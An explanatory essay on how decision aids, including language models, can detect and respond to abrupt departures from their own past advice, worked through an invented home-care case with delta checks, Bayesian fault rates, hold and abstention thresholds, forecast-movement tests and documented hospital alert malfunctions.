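# How AI decision aids should flag abrupt, extreme departures from their own past recommendations

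## What an abrupt departure is and how a decision aid can respond

A decision aid is software that recommends an action to a person, who then decides. The term covers rule-based alerts in a hospital's prescribing system, statistical models that score risk, and language models that answer in prose. Doctors, benefit agencies and grid operators use these aids for recurring decisions, so an aid builds up a history of advice about the same patient, client or district. Sometimes the newest advice departs abruptly from that history, as when an aid that has recommended continuing a drug for months now recommends stopping it.

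In an invented case, Ruth is 74, has multiple sclerosis and lives alone. Every three months a case manager from her state's home-care programme fills in an assessment, which software uses to calculate her weekly hours of help with washing, dressing and meals. The result has been 40 hours for a year, but in March it drops to 10.

The March figure is a departure, meaning a recommendation that differs from what the same system advised before in the same case or a closely similar one. If Ruth's file records that her daughter has moved in and cares for her in the evenings, that may explain the drop. If no recorded change in her case accounts for it, the departure is unexplained. The software could attach a notice, called a flag, to the 10-hour recommendation, showing that it is 30 hours below past advice and giving the reason if one is on record. A flag on a sound recommendation is a false alarm.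 Real programmes have cut home care steeply based on an algorithm's output, and clients have gone to court over the cuts.

### Where the ten hours could have come from

Perhaps a new treatment lets Ruth wash and dress without help, and the March assessment records it. In that case, the right number of hours is now 10 rather than 40.

Perhaps an input is wrong or missing. The case manager may have skipped the page on getting from bed to chair, and the software treated the blank as "needs no help", or a neighbour's assessment may have landed in Ruth's file. On the screen, either error looks like recovery. Clinical laboratories have faced the same ambiguity since the 1970s, when they began comparing a patient's new test result with the previous one, a practice called a delta check. *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks* (Hong, Cho and colleagues, 2020) describes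 how the laboratory holds back any result that differs from the last by more than a set limit until a member of staff has reviewed it. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* (Rimac, Vlašić Tanasković and colleagues, 2025) lists possible causes of such a difference: ordinary biological variation, a change in the patient's condition or therapy, a diluted sample, a tube from the wrong patient, or a transcription error.

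An abrupt departure can also occur because somebody changed the software. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts such changes by where they occur. Model-layer changes alter the model's weights, for instance through further training. System-layer changes leave the weights alone but alter the standing instructions in the prompt, the documents the system retrieves, or the routing of requests between models. Surface-layer changes include differences between a company's chatbot and its programming interface. One new line in the prompt, telling the model to count help from neighbours as care, could cut Ruth's care by 30 hours, and the agency may never hear of the change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, where a provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, from product drift, where the provider puts a different model behind the same name or withdraws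 the model. In both cases the customer keeps using the old name, and the response carries no sign of the change.

An update to the prompt can explain why the software changed its recommendation for Ruth, but the departure remains unexplained in the sense used here because a new prompt is not a fact about Ruth. The case manager still needs to know why Ruth should need less help than she did in December.

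Recommendations can also change by chance. A language model can give different answers to the same question even at "temperature zero", the setting at which it always takes the highest-scoring next word. Computers round when they add, so the same numbers added in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. The scores then differ in their last digits. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that this is enough to change the output when the top two candidates are nearly tied. Chance can affect statistical models too. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, study models that can assign the same patient a different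 risk when developers retrain them on identical data from different random starting points.

Finally, Ruth's score may be close to a threshold. If the programme gives 40 hours to anyone who scores 60 or more and 10 hours to everyone below, and she scored 60 in December and 59 in March, she loses 30 hours over a single point. That point could come from a slightly better day, a mistyped answer or a rounding difference. Miller and Blume propose measuring this fragility with the decision flip rate. The model is retrained many times with the same threshold, and the flip rate is the share of pairs of versions that disagree about one person. If 60 versions out of 100 would give Ruth 40 hours and the other 40 would give her 10, then 2,400 of the 4,950 possible pairs disagree, a flip rate of 48%. Her hours would depend largely on chance, even though every version might look equally accurate across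 the whole client population.

Only the first of these causes makes the cut clearly right. An update may be an improvement or a mistake. The probability that a drop this large comes from a fault depends on how often each cause occurs.

### Size, abruptness and irreversibility

The size of a departure is the difference between the new advice and the old, in the units of the decision, such as hours, milligrams or megawatts. Ruth's departure is 30 hours, or 75%. The choice between the absolute and percentage figures matters. Rimac and colleagues recommend absolute limits for substances the body keeps within a narrow range, such as electrolytes, and percentage limits for enzymes, where larger swings are normal.

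Judging the size of a departure also requires knowing how much results ordinarily vary. Laboratories use the reference change value, the smallest difference between two results that measurement error and normal variation in the patient would rarely produce. Hong and colleagues calculate it as k × √2 × √(CVa² + CVi²), where CVa is the imprecision of the measurement, CVi is the natural variation within one person, and k is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The √2 accounts for variation in both results. If repeated assessments of Ruth in a month when nothing changed would vary with a combined standard deviation of 2 hours, the limit would be 1.96 × 1.41 × 2, or about 5.5 hours. A fall of 3 hours would therefore count as noise, but a fall of 30 hours would not.

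Abruptness is the size of a change relative to the time over which it happens. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that can cause physical dependence, show why abruptness needs to be considered separately from size. The American Society of Addiction Medicine's *New Benzodiazepine Tapering Guideline Emphasizes Patient-Centered Approach* (2025) advises starting with a reduction of 5–10% every two to four weeks, and never stopping abruptly in a patient who is likely to be dependent. *Benzodiazepine Tapering* (Butler and Salisbury-Afshar, 2026) warns that rapid withdrawal can be life-threatening. A year-long taper and a sudden stop can both end at a dose of zero, so a measure of size alone cannot distinguish them. Power engineers define a "ramp" similarly. *Evaluating the Prediction of Wind Power Ramping Events* (2025) describes it by the change in output and the time window in which the change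 occurs. Operators have time to start other plants when 300 megawatts are lost over a day, but may not when the same amount is lost in ten minutes.

Advice can be abrupt even when the action it recommends is gradual. If an aid recommends a twelve-month taper after two years of recommending that a patient stay on a drug, its advice has reversed overnight, but the patient's dose barely changes this month. In Ruth's case, both the advice and the action are sudden.

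Here, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its harm at acceptable cost once the advice proves wrong. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which studies software agents that edit files and send messages, sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the actor can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. The paper distinguishes restoration from compensation, which leaves some effects of the action in place, and treats reversibility separately from severity. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) adds a budget for the cost of undoing an action. A shopping agent may add an item to a cart without approval, because removing it costs nothing, but may need a person's approval before placing an order that is expensive to return.

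The definition has to depend on whether the consequences can be reversed, because they may be impossible to reverse even when the decision is easy to change. The agency can restore Ruth's 40 hours in April with a few keystrokes, but that would not undo a fall in the bathroom on a morning when nobody came. Similarly, an operator can reconnect a district's power in minutes, but that may be too late for a resident whose home ventilator ran out of battery. A small change can also be irreversible, so a rule based only on size will miss some of the cases that most need review.

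### Which past advice to compare against

The obvious baseline is the last recommendation, but comparing against it misses gradual change. Suppose Ruth's hours fall from 40 to 37, 34, 31 and so on down to 10. No step exceeds 5.5 hours, so no flag appears, though after ten assessments she has lost as much care as in the sudden case. Measures from weather forecasting do not solve this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes the Flip-Flop Index, which adds up all the movements in a series of forecasts, subtracts the range between the highest and lowest, and divides the result by the number of forecasts. The series 40, 10, 40 moves by 60 in total over a range of 30, so it scores 30 ÷ 3 = 10. The slow slide from 40 to 10 scores zero, and so does Ruth's sudden drop (40, 40, 40, 40, 10), because the index detects only reversals in direction.

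A longer history, such as the median of the past year, catches the slide but works less well after a genuine change. If Ruth really has recovered, the next sound recommendation of 10 hours will also be far below her median and set off another false alarm. Comparisons with older records are also harder to interpret. Rimac and colleagues note that the longer the interval between two blood tests, the more likely it is that something other than a mislabelled sample explains the difference. For routine chemistry tests, they suggest an interval of two to five days in hospitals and a much longer one in primary care.

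The remaining option, and the only one for a new client, is to compare the advice with advice given in similar cases. How well this works depends on how much people differ from one another. Laboratories use an "index of individuality", the variation within one person divided by the variation between people. When the index is low (below about 0.6, according to Rimac and colleagues), each person's results stay within a narrow range of their own, so that person's history is the more sensitive test. The care needs of someone with a stable disability probably follow this pattern. Similar cases can also help detect the effects of an update. If an update cut everyone in Ruth's position to 10 hours, her advice would match what her peers received this month but not what they received last year.

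### Five responses

If the comparison shows a large unexplained drop, the decision aid or the programme that runs it can respond in five ways. These differ in what people learn and in how many hours Ruth gets while people try to explain the drop.

| Response | What the staff learn | What Ruth receives meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | The case manager sees 10 hours and a notice that this is 30 below past advice | Whatever the case manager decides, at once |
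| Abstention | The case manager sees no figure and a statement that the aid declines to give one | Whatever the programme's default is |
| Escalation | A reviewer with authority and time sees both figures and the file | Whatever the rules provide during review |
| Hold | The case manager sees that 40 stays in force and that 10 is under review | 40 hours |
| Limit on the size of the change | The case manager sees 35 hours, and no sign of the 10 unless a flag accompanies it | 35 hours |

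None of these tells Ruth anything. She learns of the departure only if the programme passes the notice on.

Abstention and escalation are easy to confuse because in both the software gives no recommendation. *READY or Not* (2026) draws on research into "learning to defer", which studies models that either make a prediction or pass the case to another decision-maker. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes deferral from other systems by what happens after the model abstains. In deferral a human expert usually takes over, whereas other systems apply an automatic rule. This difference matters for Ruth. If her authorisation lapses at the end of March unless someone enters a new figure, an abstention that looks cautious cuts her hours to zero.

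US law already contains a hold for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, if a beneficiary has received the required advance notice of a cut and asks for a hearing before it takes effect, the agency may not reduce services until the hearing decision. The exception is when the hearing finds that the only issue is one of law or policy and the agency promptly says in writing that it will go ahead. This roughly separates a deliberate change of rules from a dispute about the facts of one case. If the agency wins, it may try to recover the cost of the extra care. The beneficiary, not the software, triggers this hold, so it helps only people who understand the notice and act in time. A hold can also prolong harm, for example by keeping a drug dose steady while a patient's kidneys fail.

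Hurricane forecasters use the last response, limiting the size of each change. Zelinsky and Pasch (2023), in *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*, explain that the US National Hurricane Center normally changes its official track in small increments, because making a big change and then reversing it damages credibility. The Center would rather lag events a little. During Hurricane Dennis in July 2005, the computer models shifted sharply west toward New Orleans, but the forecasters moved the official track only as far as Alabama, and within a day most of the models had shifted back. Forecasters get new guidance every six hours, however, while Ruth's next assessment is three months away. With a limit of 5 hours per assessment, a persistent fault could cut her hours from 40 to 10 in a year and a half without any single result looking surprising.

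### Who makes the comparison

A flag can come from the advising model itself, as a self-report, or from an external monitor, meaning separate software or staff that compare the system's output with its record. A self-report has the advantage that a language model can put its reasons into words, but the model needs its past advice in front of it. Anthropic's *working with messages*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. If the home-care software sends only the March assessment, the model has no access to the four earlier recommendations of 40 hours and would have no basis for saying that 10 hours fits past advice.

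Supplying the history removes that obstacle, but the self-report still comes from the same model and inputs as the recommendation. If the model reads a blank page as "needs no help", it can produce both the wrong number and a fluent account of Ruth's improvement.

An external monitor avoids this to the extent that it works from its own records, which should include each recommendation, its date, its inputs and the software version. The monitor can be quite simple. *RADE* (2026) defines a drift statistic, D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)], the probability that two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request. The operator estimates it on a fixed set of test requests. If the value is above zero, someone should inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, though the update may be an improvement. "Outcome" needs a careful definition. If the monitor records only whether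 the system answered, abstained or escalated, then 40 hours and 10 hours both count as "answered", and the monitor misses Ruth's case.

### The question in dispute

The first reason to disclose a departure is that the case manager may not otherwise notice it. Someone new to Ruth's file in March sees an assessment and the number 10, which plenty of clients receive. The 10 looks strange only next to the earlier 40. A flag shows the two numbers together while there is still time to notice the blank page.

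However, flags take time to review and can discourage useful changes in advice. *Stabilizing distribution-free probabilistic forecasts* (Van Belle, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off in forecasting. Revisions force people to rework their plans and can erode trust, but a forecaster who never revises gives up the accuracy that new information brings. The paper quotes the economist William Nordhaus on a forecaster who smoothed his numbers because "a more accurate but jumpy forecast would drive his customers crazy". A flag could also lead a decision aid's users to favour stability over accuracy, because it presents the old advice as normal and the new advice as suspect. A busy case manager may go back to 40 even when 40 was the long-standing error. Hong and colleagues warn that too many false alarms delay a laboratory's work and its reports. Delay is most harmful when the sudden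 advice is right and urgent, as when an aid says to stop a drug that has begun to poison the patient.

Both sides can accept that some departures are faults and others are corrections. They disagree about how often a reviewer who sees a flag can tell the difference, and about what happens to the patient or client while the reviewer investigates.

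## Theory of when a sharp change of advice signals a fault

A reviewer who sees Ruth's hours fall from 40 to 10 wants to know how likely it is that something has gone wrong. The reviewer can't tell from the size of the drop alone, but can calculate the probability with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, if the agency also knows how common faults are and how often sound advice changes just as sharply.

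### How likely a fault is

In an invented example, a fault (a wrong input, a bad update or a defect in the model) affects 1 recommendation in 1,000, and half of all faults produce an extreme departure. Among fault-free recommendations, 5 in 1,000 are also extreme departures, because some clients recover or move in with relatives.

Out of 200,000 recommendations, 200 are then faulty, and 100 of those are extreme departures. The other 199,800 are sound, but 999 of them are also extreme departures. An extreme departure is therefore a fault in 100 of 1,099 cases, or about 9%. A faulty calculation is 100 times as likely as a sound one to produce an extreme departure, but sound calculations still produce most of them because they are so much more common.

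The reviewer can judge a departure better by checking whether the inputs also changed. Suppose 90% of sound departures come with a matching change in the inputs, such as a new carer in the household, but only 10% of faulty ones do.

| Extreme departures | Sound | Faulty | Share that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a matching change in the inputs | 899 | 10 | 1% |
| Without one | 100 | 90 | 47% |
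| All | 999 | 100 | 9% |

An unexplained departure now has a nearly 50% chance of coming from a fault, and an explained one is almost certainly fine. Flagging only the unexplained ones cuts the number of flags from 1,099 to 190 and misses only 10 more faults. It finds only 90 of the 200 faults, mainly because half of all faults never produce an extreme departure.

The 10% is the least certain of these figures. If a neighbour's assessment were put in Ruth's file, every input would change in a way that fits a recommendation of 10 hours, and a skipped page could also look like an explanation. If half of the faulty departures look explained in this way, the share of faults falls to 33% among unexplained departures and rises to 5% among explained ones. An agency can reduce this problem by treating blanks as missing data and by accepting a change as an explanation only when a staff member has confirmed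 that it applies to that client.

The rate of faults matters just as much, and it can change. If an update raises it to 1 in 100, half of all extreme departures are faults, as are 90% of the unexplained ones. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, only 8% of unexplained extreme departures are faults. The same 30-hour drop may therefore warrant a phone call in one month and a halt to the whole system in another. Agencies rarely know these rates at first, so they have to record what each review finds in order to estimate them.

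### When to hold the old course

Knowing the probability of a fault does not settle what to do about it. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the loss from carrying out a wrong irreversible action, and *C* the cost of delaying a right one. Acting at once does harm only if the advice is faulty, so its expected loss is *p* × *L*. Holding does harm only if the advice is sound, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The agency should hold when

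*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

Suppose wrongly cutting Ruth's care would do 40 units of harm, on whatever scale the agency uses, and a few weeks of unneeded care would do 10. The threshold for holding a cut is then 10 / (10 + 40), or 20%. The agency would hold an unexplained departure, at 47%, but not an explained one, at 1%. If it never looked at the inputs, it would have only the overall figure of 9% and would hold nothing.

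Suppose a hospital aid has recommended the same drug for months and suddenly recommends stopping it because the patient may be suffering from poisoning. The loss from a wrong stop is still 40, but the loss from delaying a right one is 60, so the threshold for holding the advice rises to 60 / 100, or 60%. At a 47% chance of a fault, the expected loss is 19 from acting and 32 from holding. Holding would therefore be the worse choice, even though the advice is almost as likely to be wrong as right. A flag, however, takes the doctor a few seconds to read and delays nothing, and a doctor who sees it can stop the drug and repeat the blood test at the same time.

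The rule assumes that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only a fraction *r*, a hold prevents that fraction of the loss, and the threshold becomes *C* / (*rL* + *C*). With the original losses of 40 and 10, the threshold rises from 20% to 33% if reviewers catch half the faults, and to 50% if they catch a quarter, in which case Ruth's unexplained departure no longer justifies a hold. Each hold also uses up some of the reviewers' limited attention, which raises the threshold further. An agency with poor reviewers should therefore hold less often than one with good reviewers, even though it may also have more faults.

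### When to abstain

A hold applies to advice that the aid has already produced. Chow worked out when a system should decline to answer at all in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule as a comparison of losses, in which the system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer is greater than the loss from giving none.

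In Ruth's case the aid can recommend cutting the hours or keeping them, or it can abstain. Let *q* be the probability that the cut is right. A wrong cut has a loss of 40, so recommending the cut has an expected loss of 40 × (1 − *q*). Wrongly keeping the old hours has a loss of 10, so recommending that has an expected loss of 10 × *q*. If abstaining has a loss of 5, because a case manager must work out the hours by hand, it is better than either recommendation when *q* is between 50% and 87.5%. This range is towards the high end because a wrong cut does more harm than wrongly keeping the old hours.

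An aid that had to answer would switch from "keep" to "cut" at 80%, where both answers have an expected loss of 8. Abstaining is therefore never the better choice if it causes a loss of more than 8. Ruth's loss may well be greater than that if her authorisation lapses when nobody enters a figure.

All of this depends on *q* being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when the estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and abstentions. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. Separate thresholds can correct for a model that is regularly overconfident in one answer, but they help less with a sudden fault. A model that has read a blank page as "needs no help" may be 99% sure of the cut, far above the 87.5% threshold, and would therefore answer instead of abstaining.

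Comparing a recommendation with past advice adds information that the model's confidence leaves out. The cut is unexplained, so the chance of a fault is 47%. If faulty advice is never right, the probability that the cut is right falls from 99% to 0.53 × 0.99, or 52%, which is within the range for abstention. A confidence threshold is good at finding cases where the model is uncertain. Adding a departure check can catch some of the cases where it is confident but wrong.

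### What waiting is worth

Economists have studied a similar problem in environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, examined choices such as whether to develop a wilderness, where the benefits are uncertain and the damage is permanent. They found that the prospect of learning more is a reason to wait, even for a risk-neutral decision-maker. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

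Suppose there is a 30% chance that Ruth's cut is a fault, and the agency's loss from never making a justified cut would be 30. If the agency had to make a permanent choice now, the expected loss would be 0.3 × 40 = 12 from cutting the hours and 0.7 × 30 = 21 from keeping them, so it would cut. But if a short hold will reveal the truth, the expected loss from holding is only 0.7 × 10 = 7. An agency that overlooks the chance to learn would make the wrong choice here even if its probabilities and losses were all correct.

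Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes information about the consequences arrives with time, whatever the developer does. But if Ruth's case waits in a queue and nobody telephones her or opens the assessment, the agency learns nothing, loses the 7 and then faces the same choice as before. Waiting can also delay information when a person learns by acting, as when a doctor stops a drug to find out whether it is causing a rash.

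Keeping to the old course while anyone is in doubt is safe only when the delay is harmless or its effects can be reversed. The OECD points out that either choice in a decision can be irreversible, since money spent on a specialised asset such as a fishing fleet may be as hard to recover as a lost habitat. The problem is more serious for a patient whose kidneys are failing on an unchanged dose, or for an operator who waits too long to cut off one district in a shortage and loses the whole network. In such cases waiting also removes options. The figure of 60 for delay in the emergency example was a crude way of counting this loss.

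Losses from delay usually grow with time, so the length of a hold matters as much as the decision to impose one. At a 47% chance of a fault and a loss of 40, a hold that loses 2 an hour is worth imposing if the review takes less than about 18 hours. If the hold loses 30 an hour, the limit is about 70 minutes. A hold should have an expiry time, and someone has to decide in advance what happens when it runs out.

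The theory is also less settled for doses than for yes-or-no decisions. Arrow, Fisher and Henry dealt with all-or-nothing choices or simple linear benefits. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than most economists had recognised. But it fails for people with a low "elasticity of intertemporal substitution", who are very unwilling to accept a worse result now for a better one later, as a patient in severe pain might be.

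### Whether forecasts move too much

Besides judging each departure on its own, an agency with a long record can check whether an aid changes its advice too much in general, without knowing the right answer in any single case. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a way to do this for forecasts of events.

Augenblick and Rabin's method relies on the principle that nobody should be able to predict the direction of a rational forecaster's next revision. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance, and expects to say 70% next week, should say 70% today. Mathematicians call a sequence of forecasts with this property a martingale. Augenblick and Rabin define a forecast's movement as the sum of its squared changes, and its uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the forecast probability. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%.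 For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty, over any period and for any source of information.

The working-paper version, Augenblick and Rabin (2019), illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

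In the proof, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty for a revision from π to π′ simplifies to (2π − 1)(π − π′). A rational forecaster's π′ equals π on average, so the expression is zero on average.

To test an aid, an auditor averages this difference over many revisions and divides by its standard error. A large positive result indicates excess movement, meaning that the aid keeps revising its forecast without a matching gain in certainty. Sometimes a single record is enough to show this. For a question that starts at 50% and will eventually have a definite answer, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Suppose an aid forecasts whether Ruth will be in a nursing home on 31 December, and successively gives 50%, 90%, 10%, 90%, 10% and 90%. The total movement is 0.16 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.72, just over the limit.

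The martingale property also limits how often a sound aid can sharply reverse its advice. A rational forecaster who gives something a 5% chance can become certain of it at most 5% of the time. Likewise, an aid that assigns a 99.5% probability to the present course being right should later assign 100% to its being wrong in at most 5 cases out of 1,000. If its record has 30 such reversals per 1,000, either its earlier confidence was too high or something else is wrong with it.

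People fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that their forecasts moved about 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Language models may fail it too. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models choose successive batches of experiments on proteins, catalysts and other materials. A separate model read their written reasoning and estimated how strongly they favoured each option. All five overreacted to new data, and their beliefs moved about three times as much at the first update as at later ones. These were chemistry problems with small budgets, so the result is a reason to test language models that advise on care, but it is not yet evidence of how those models behave.

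Akke and colleagues also found that random error in measuring a belief looks like movement, so even a perfect forecaster seems to overreact. In their simulation of a fully rational agent, the uncorrected test showed an excess of 0.024 per step. After they subtracted an estimate of the noise, the excess was indistinguishable from zero. However, if an aid gives a different probability each time it runs on the same file, and the case manager sees those numbers, the variation is part of the aid's behaviour and an auditor should not subtract it.

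An aid can pass the test while forecasting the wrong thing. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that someone who reasons correctly from information about a different situation will pass. For example, an aid that used a neighbour's file instead of the user's could pass by reasoning correctly about the neighbour.

The test also does not apply directly to doses or hours of care. A forecast about 31 December concerns one fixed fact, and uncertainty about it should shrink as the date approaches, but the right dose of insulin changes with the patient's meals, weight and kidney function. A good aid may revise the dose up and down for years without becoming more certain, and the test would make that aid look very erratic.

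A movement of 0.8 is large for a probability because probabilities run from 0 to 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when a quantity has no known range, any sequence of estimates, however wild, could be quite likely for a rational forecaster. The equality holds again if the forecaster also reports a variance, since expected squared movement then equals the expected fall in variance, but only if the quantity itself does not change. For a dosing aid, an auditor can test the forecasts behind the dose, such as the chance of a serious bleed before a fixed date. The date has to be fixed because "within the next 30 days" covers a different period each day.

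### Does comparison with the past favour stale advice?

The worry that flags favour the old advice is most serious if Ruth's 40 hours were a mistake from the start, because the flag then appears on the first correct recommendation she has received. Old data can make an aid too slow to change its advice even without a flag. Augenblick and Rabin tested the win probabilities that the baseball website FanGraphs publishes during games, which are based on the results of similar situations over about ten years. The forecasts moved 7% less than they should have. One explanation they suggest is that the game had changed and the old results no longer fitted.

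Language models can also become entrenched in their beliefs. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its next revision, which it should not do in a rational reasoner. Under this measure, a model that leans towards "yes" and reliably leans further that way after more reasoning counts as entrenched. According to Akke and colleagues, the paper found entrenchment where models reasoned repeatedly about real events or academic papers. They suggest that the lack of new data in that work may explain why their own models erred in the opposite direction.

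Much of the objection disappears if the agency follows the calculation, because it does not assume that the old advice was right. When a recorded change accounts for the new figure, the chance of a fault is about 1% and the advice should go through. The hold rule also takes into account the harm from delay, so holding an urgent correction requires a higher chance of a fault. A monitor can also flag advice that stays the same after a major change in the facts. If Ruth has a stroke in June and her hours do not change, that deserves a flag as much as the drop in March did.

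*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A case manager may therefore resist a large, well-supported change even without a warning, and a flag could add to that resistance. A flag that gives the recorded reason for the change should do less harm than one that only reports its size.

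The objection still applies when an update corrects an old error. The facts about the clients have not changed, so every correction counts as unexplained. Suppose the update produces sound corrections in 50 of every 1,000 cases, while faults stay as common as before. The chance that an unexplained departure is a fault then drops from 47% to under 1%, and an agency that kept using the old figure would delay proper care for thousands of people. But the update could itself be the fault, in which case nearly all of those departures are wrong. Since the departures are either nearly all right or nearly all wrong, reviewing them one at a time wastes effort. The agency should examine the update itself, preferably before any client's hours change.

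### Catching slow drift

The opposite complaint is that comparing a recommendation with the last one misses gradual change, such as Ruth's slide from 40 hours to 10 in steps of 3. A fixed baseline of 40 catches that slide, because the second step, to 34, is already 6 hours below it. But a fixed baseline misses a smaller loss that persists. If an error leaves Ruth about 3 hours a week short indefinitely, every result may look normal.

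Quality engineers detect small, lasting shifts with a cumulative sum, and the method suits hospital alerts as well as factory output. It adds up the shortfalls from a target, after deducting a small allowance for ordinary variation:

*S*(new) = the larger of 0 and *S*(old) + (target − result − allowance).

The monitor raises a flag when *S* passes a chosen limit. A run of normal results brings *S* back towards zero, while a persistent shortfall keeps adding to it. Suppose Ruth's target is 40 hours, the allowance is 1 and the limit is 10.

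| Assessment | Hours | Shortfall minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 36 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 38 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 37 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 36 | 3 | 11 |

None of these results is more than 4 hours below the target, and none differs from the one before by more than 3, but the sum passes 10 at the sixth assessment. The sudden drop to 10 hours would be caught immediately, since it alone adds 29. The sum also addresses the weakness of capping each change at 5 hours, because results of 35 and then 30 bring it to 13 at the second assessment. To catch unexpected increases, the monitor needs a second sum with the signs reversed.

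Engineers describe the tradeoff in setting the limit by the average run length, the number of results they expect before a flag. They want this number to be high when nothing is wrong and low when something is, but a higher limit raises it in both cases.

A client assessed four times a year would need a year and a half to produce six results, which is too long to go without care. An agency can find a shared fault much sooner by pooling its clients' results. If one person's assessments have a standard deviation of 2 hours, as assumed earlier, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 hours. Averaging that difference over 100 clients whose results vary independently reduces the standard deviation to about 0.28 hours. An update that cut everyone's hours by 2 would therefore be clear after the first hundred assessments, although in Ruth's file alone it would look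 like ordinary variation.

Like a median of past advice, the target goes out of date when the client's needs really change. The agency can reset it once a reviewer has confirmed the new level. The software should not reset the target automatically after each result, because the monitor would then go back to comparing Ruth's new assessment only with her last one.

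## Monitoring records from hospital decision support

Hospitals already keep the kind of pooled record that would expose a shared fault in Ruth's home-care programme. Their patient-record systems log every alert they display. Most alerts come from simple rules that suggest a test, a vaccine or a drug when a patient meets certain conditions. An external monitor can track how often each rule fires per day over many years without opening any patient's file.

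### Four malfunctions in one hospital

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The first involved amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that often disturbs the thyroid. A rule reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code and still triggered reminders, and new patients would not have triggered one for a year anyway. The number of reminders therefore held steady at first, then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. In February 2013 Wright tried to show the reminder to an audience, and it did not appear.

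The team then plotted the history of all 201 active alerts. One graph showed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011, while the matching reminders for children aged one, three and four carried on normally. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, on sex and smoking status, without entering any values for them. The software treated the empty conditions as false, so the rule could never fire. The staff's change log had no entry for this rule since 2006, and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had changed. Their best guess is that an engineer opened the wrong rule.

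The other two faults produced too many alerts. In one, a software upgrade included a cleanup of the reminder code that nobody expected to have any effect, but reminders began to appear for the wrong patients. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy carried suggestions for a mammogram and a Pap smear. In the last case, a separate service that classifies drugs failed after a server restart and reported that no drug was an antiplatelet, a clot-preventing drug such as aspirin. Doctors then saw advice to start an antiplatelet for patients with coronary artery disease who were already taking one.

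| Rule | Duration | Alerts shown | Alerts expected | How staff noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test with amiodarone | Over 3 years | 23,519 | 33,293 | It failed in a demonstration |
| Lead test at age two | 850 days | 176,708 too few | – | A graph of past firings |
| All reminders, after the upgrade | A few days | 1,240,017 | 380,835 | Users complained at once |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 19 days | 94,343 | 24,751 | Users complained almost at once |

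Wright and colleagues estimated the expected number of alerts by fitting a trend to the periods when each rule worked and adjusting for weekends. The figures count alerts, and one visit can produce several, so the lead figure may overstate how many children missed a reminder. They did not estimate harm.

Comparing each patient's advice with earlier advice to the same patient would have done little to detect the first two faults. Someone who started amiodarone in 2010 had never triggered a thyroid reminder, and the lead reminder applies only between 23 and 29 months of age, so there was hardly any past advice to compare. A comparison with similar patients would have detected the amiodarone fault, because patients with the old code still triggered reminders while those with the new code did not.

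### Why missing alerts last longer

Faults that added alerts lasted days or weeks, while faults that removed them lasted years. Doctors complain when a wrong alert interrupts them with advice that makes no sense. An abstention would be visible, but when a rule stops working, the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who needs nothing.

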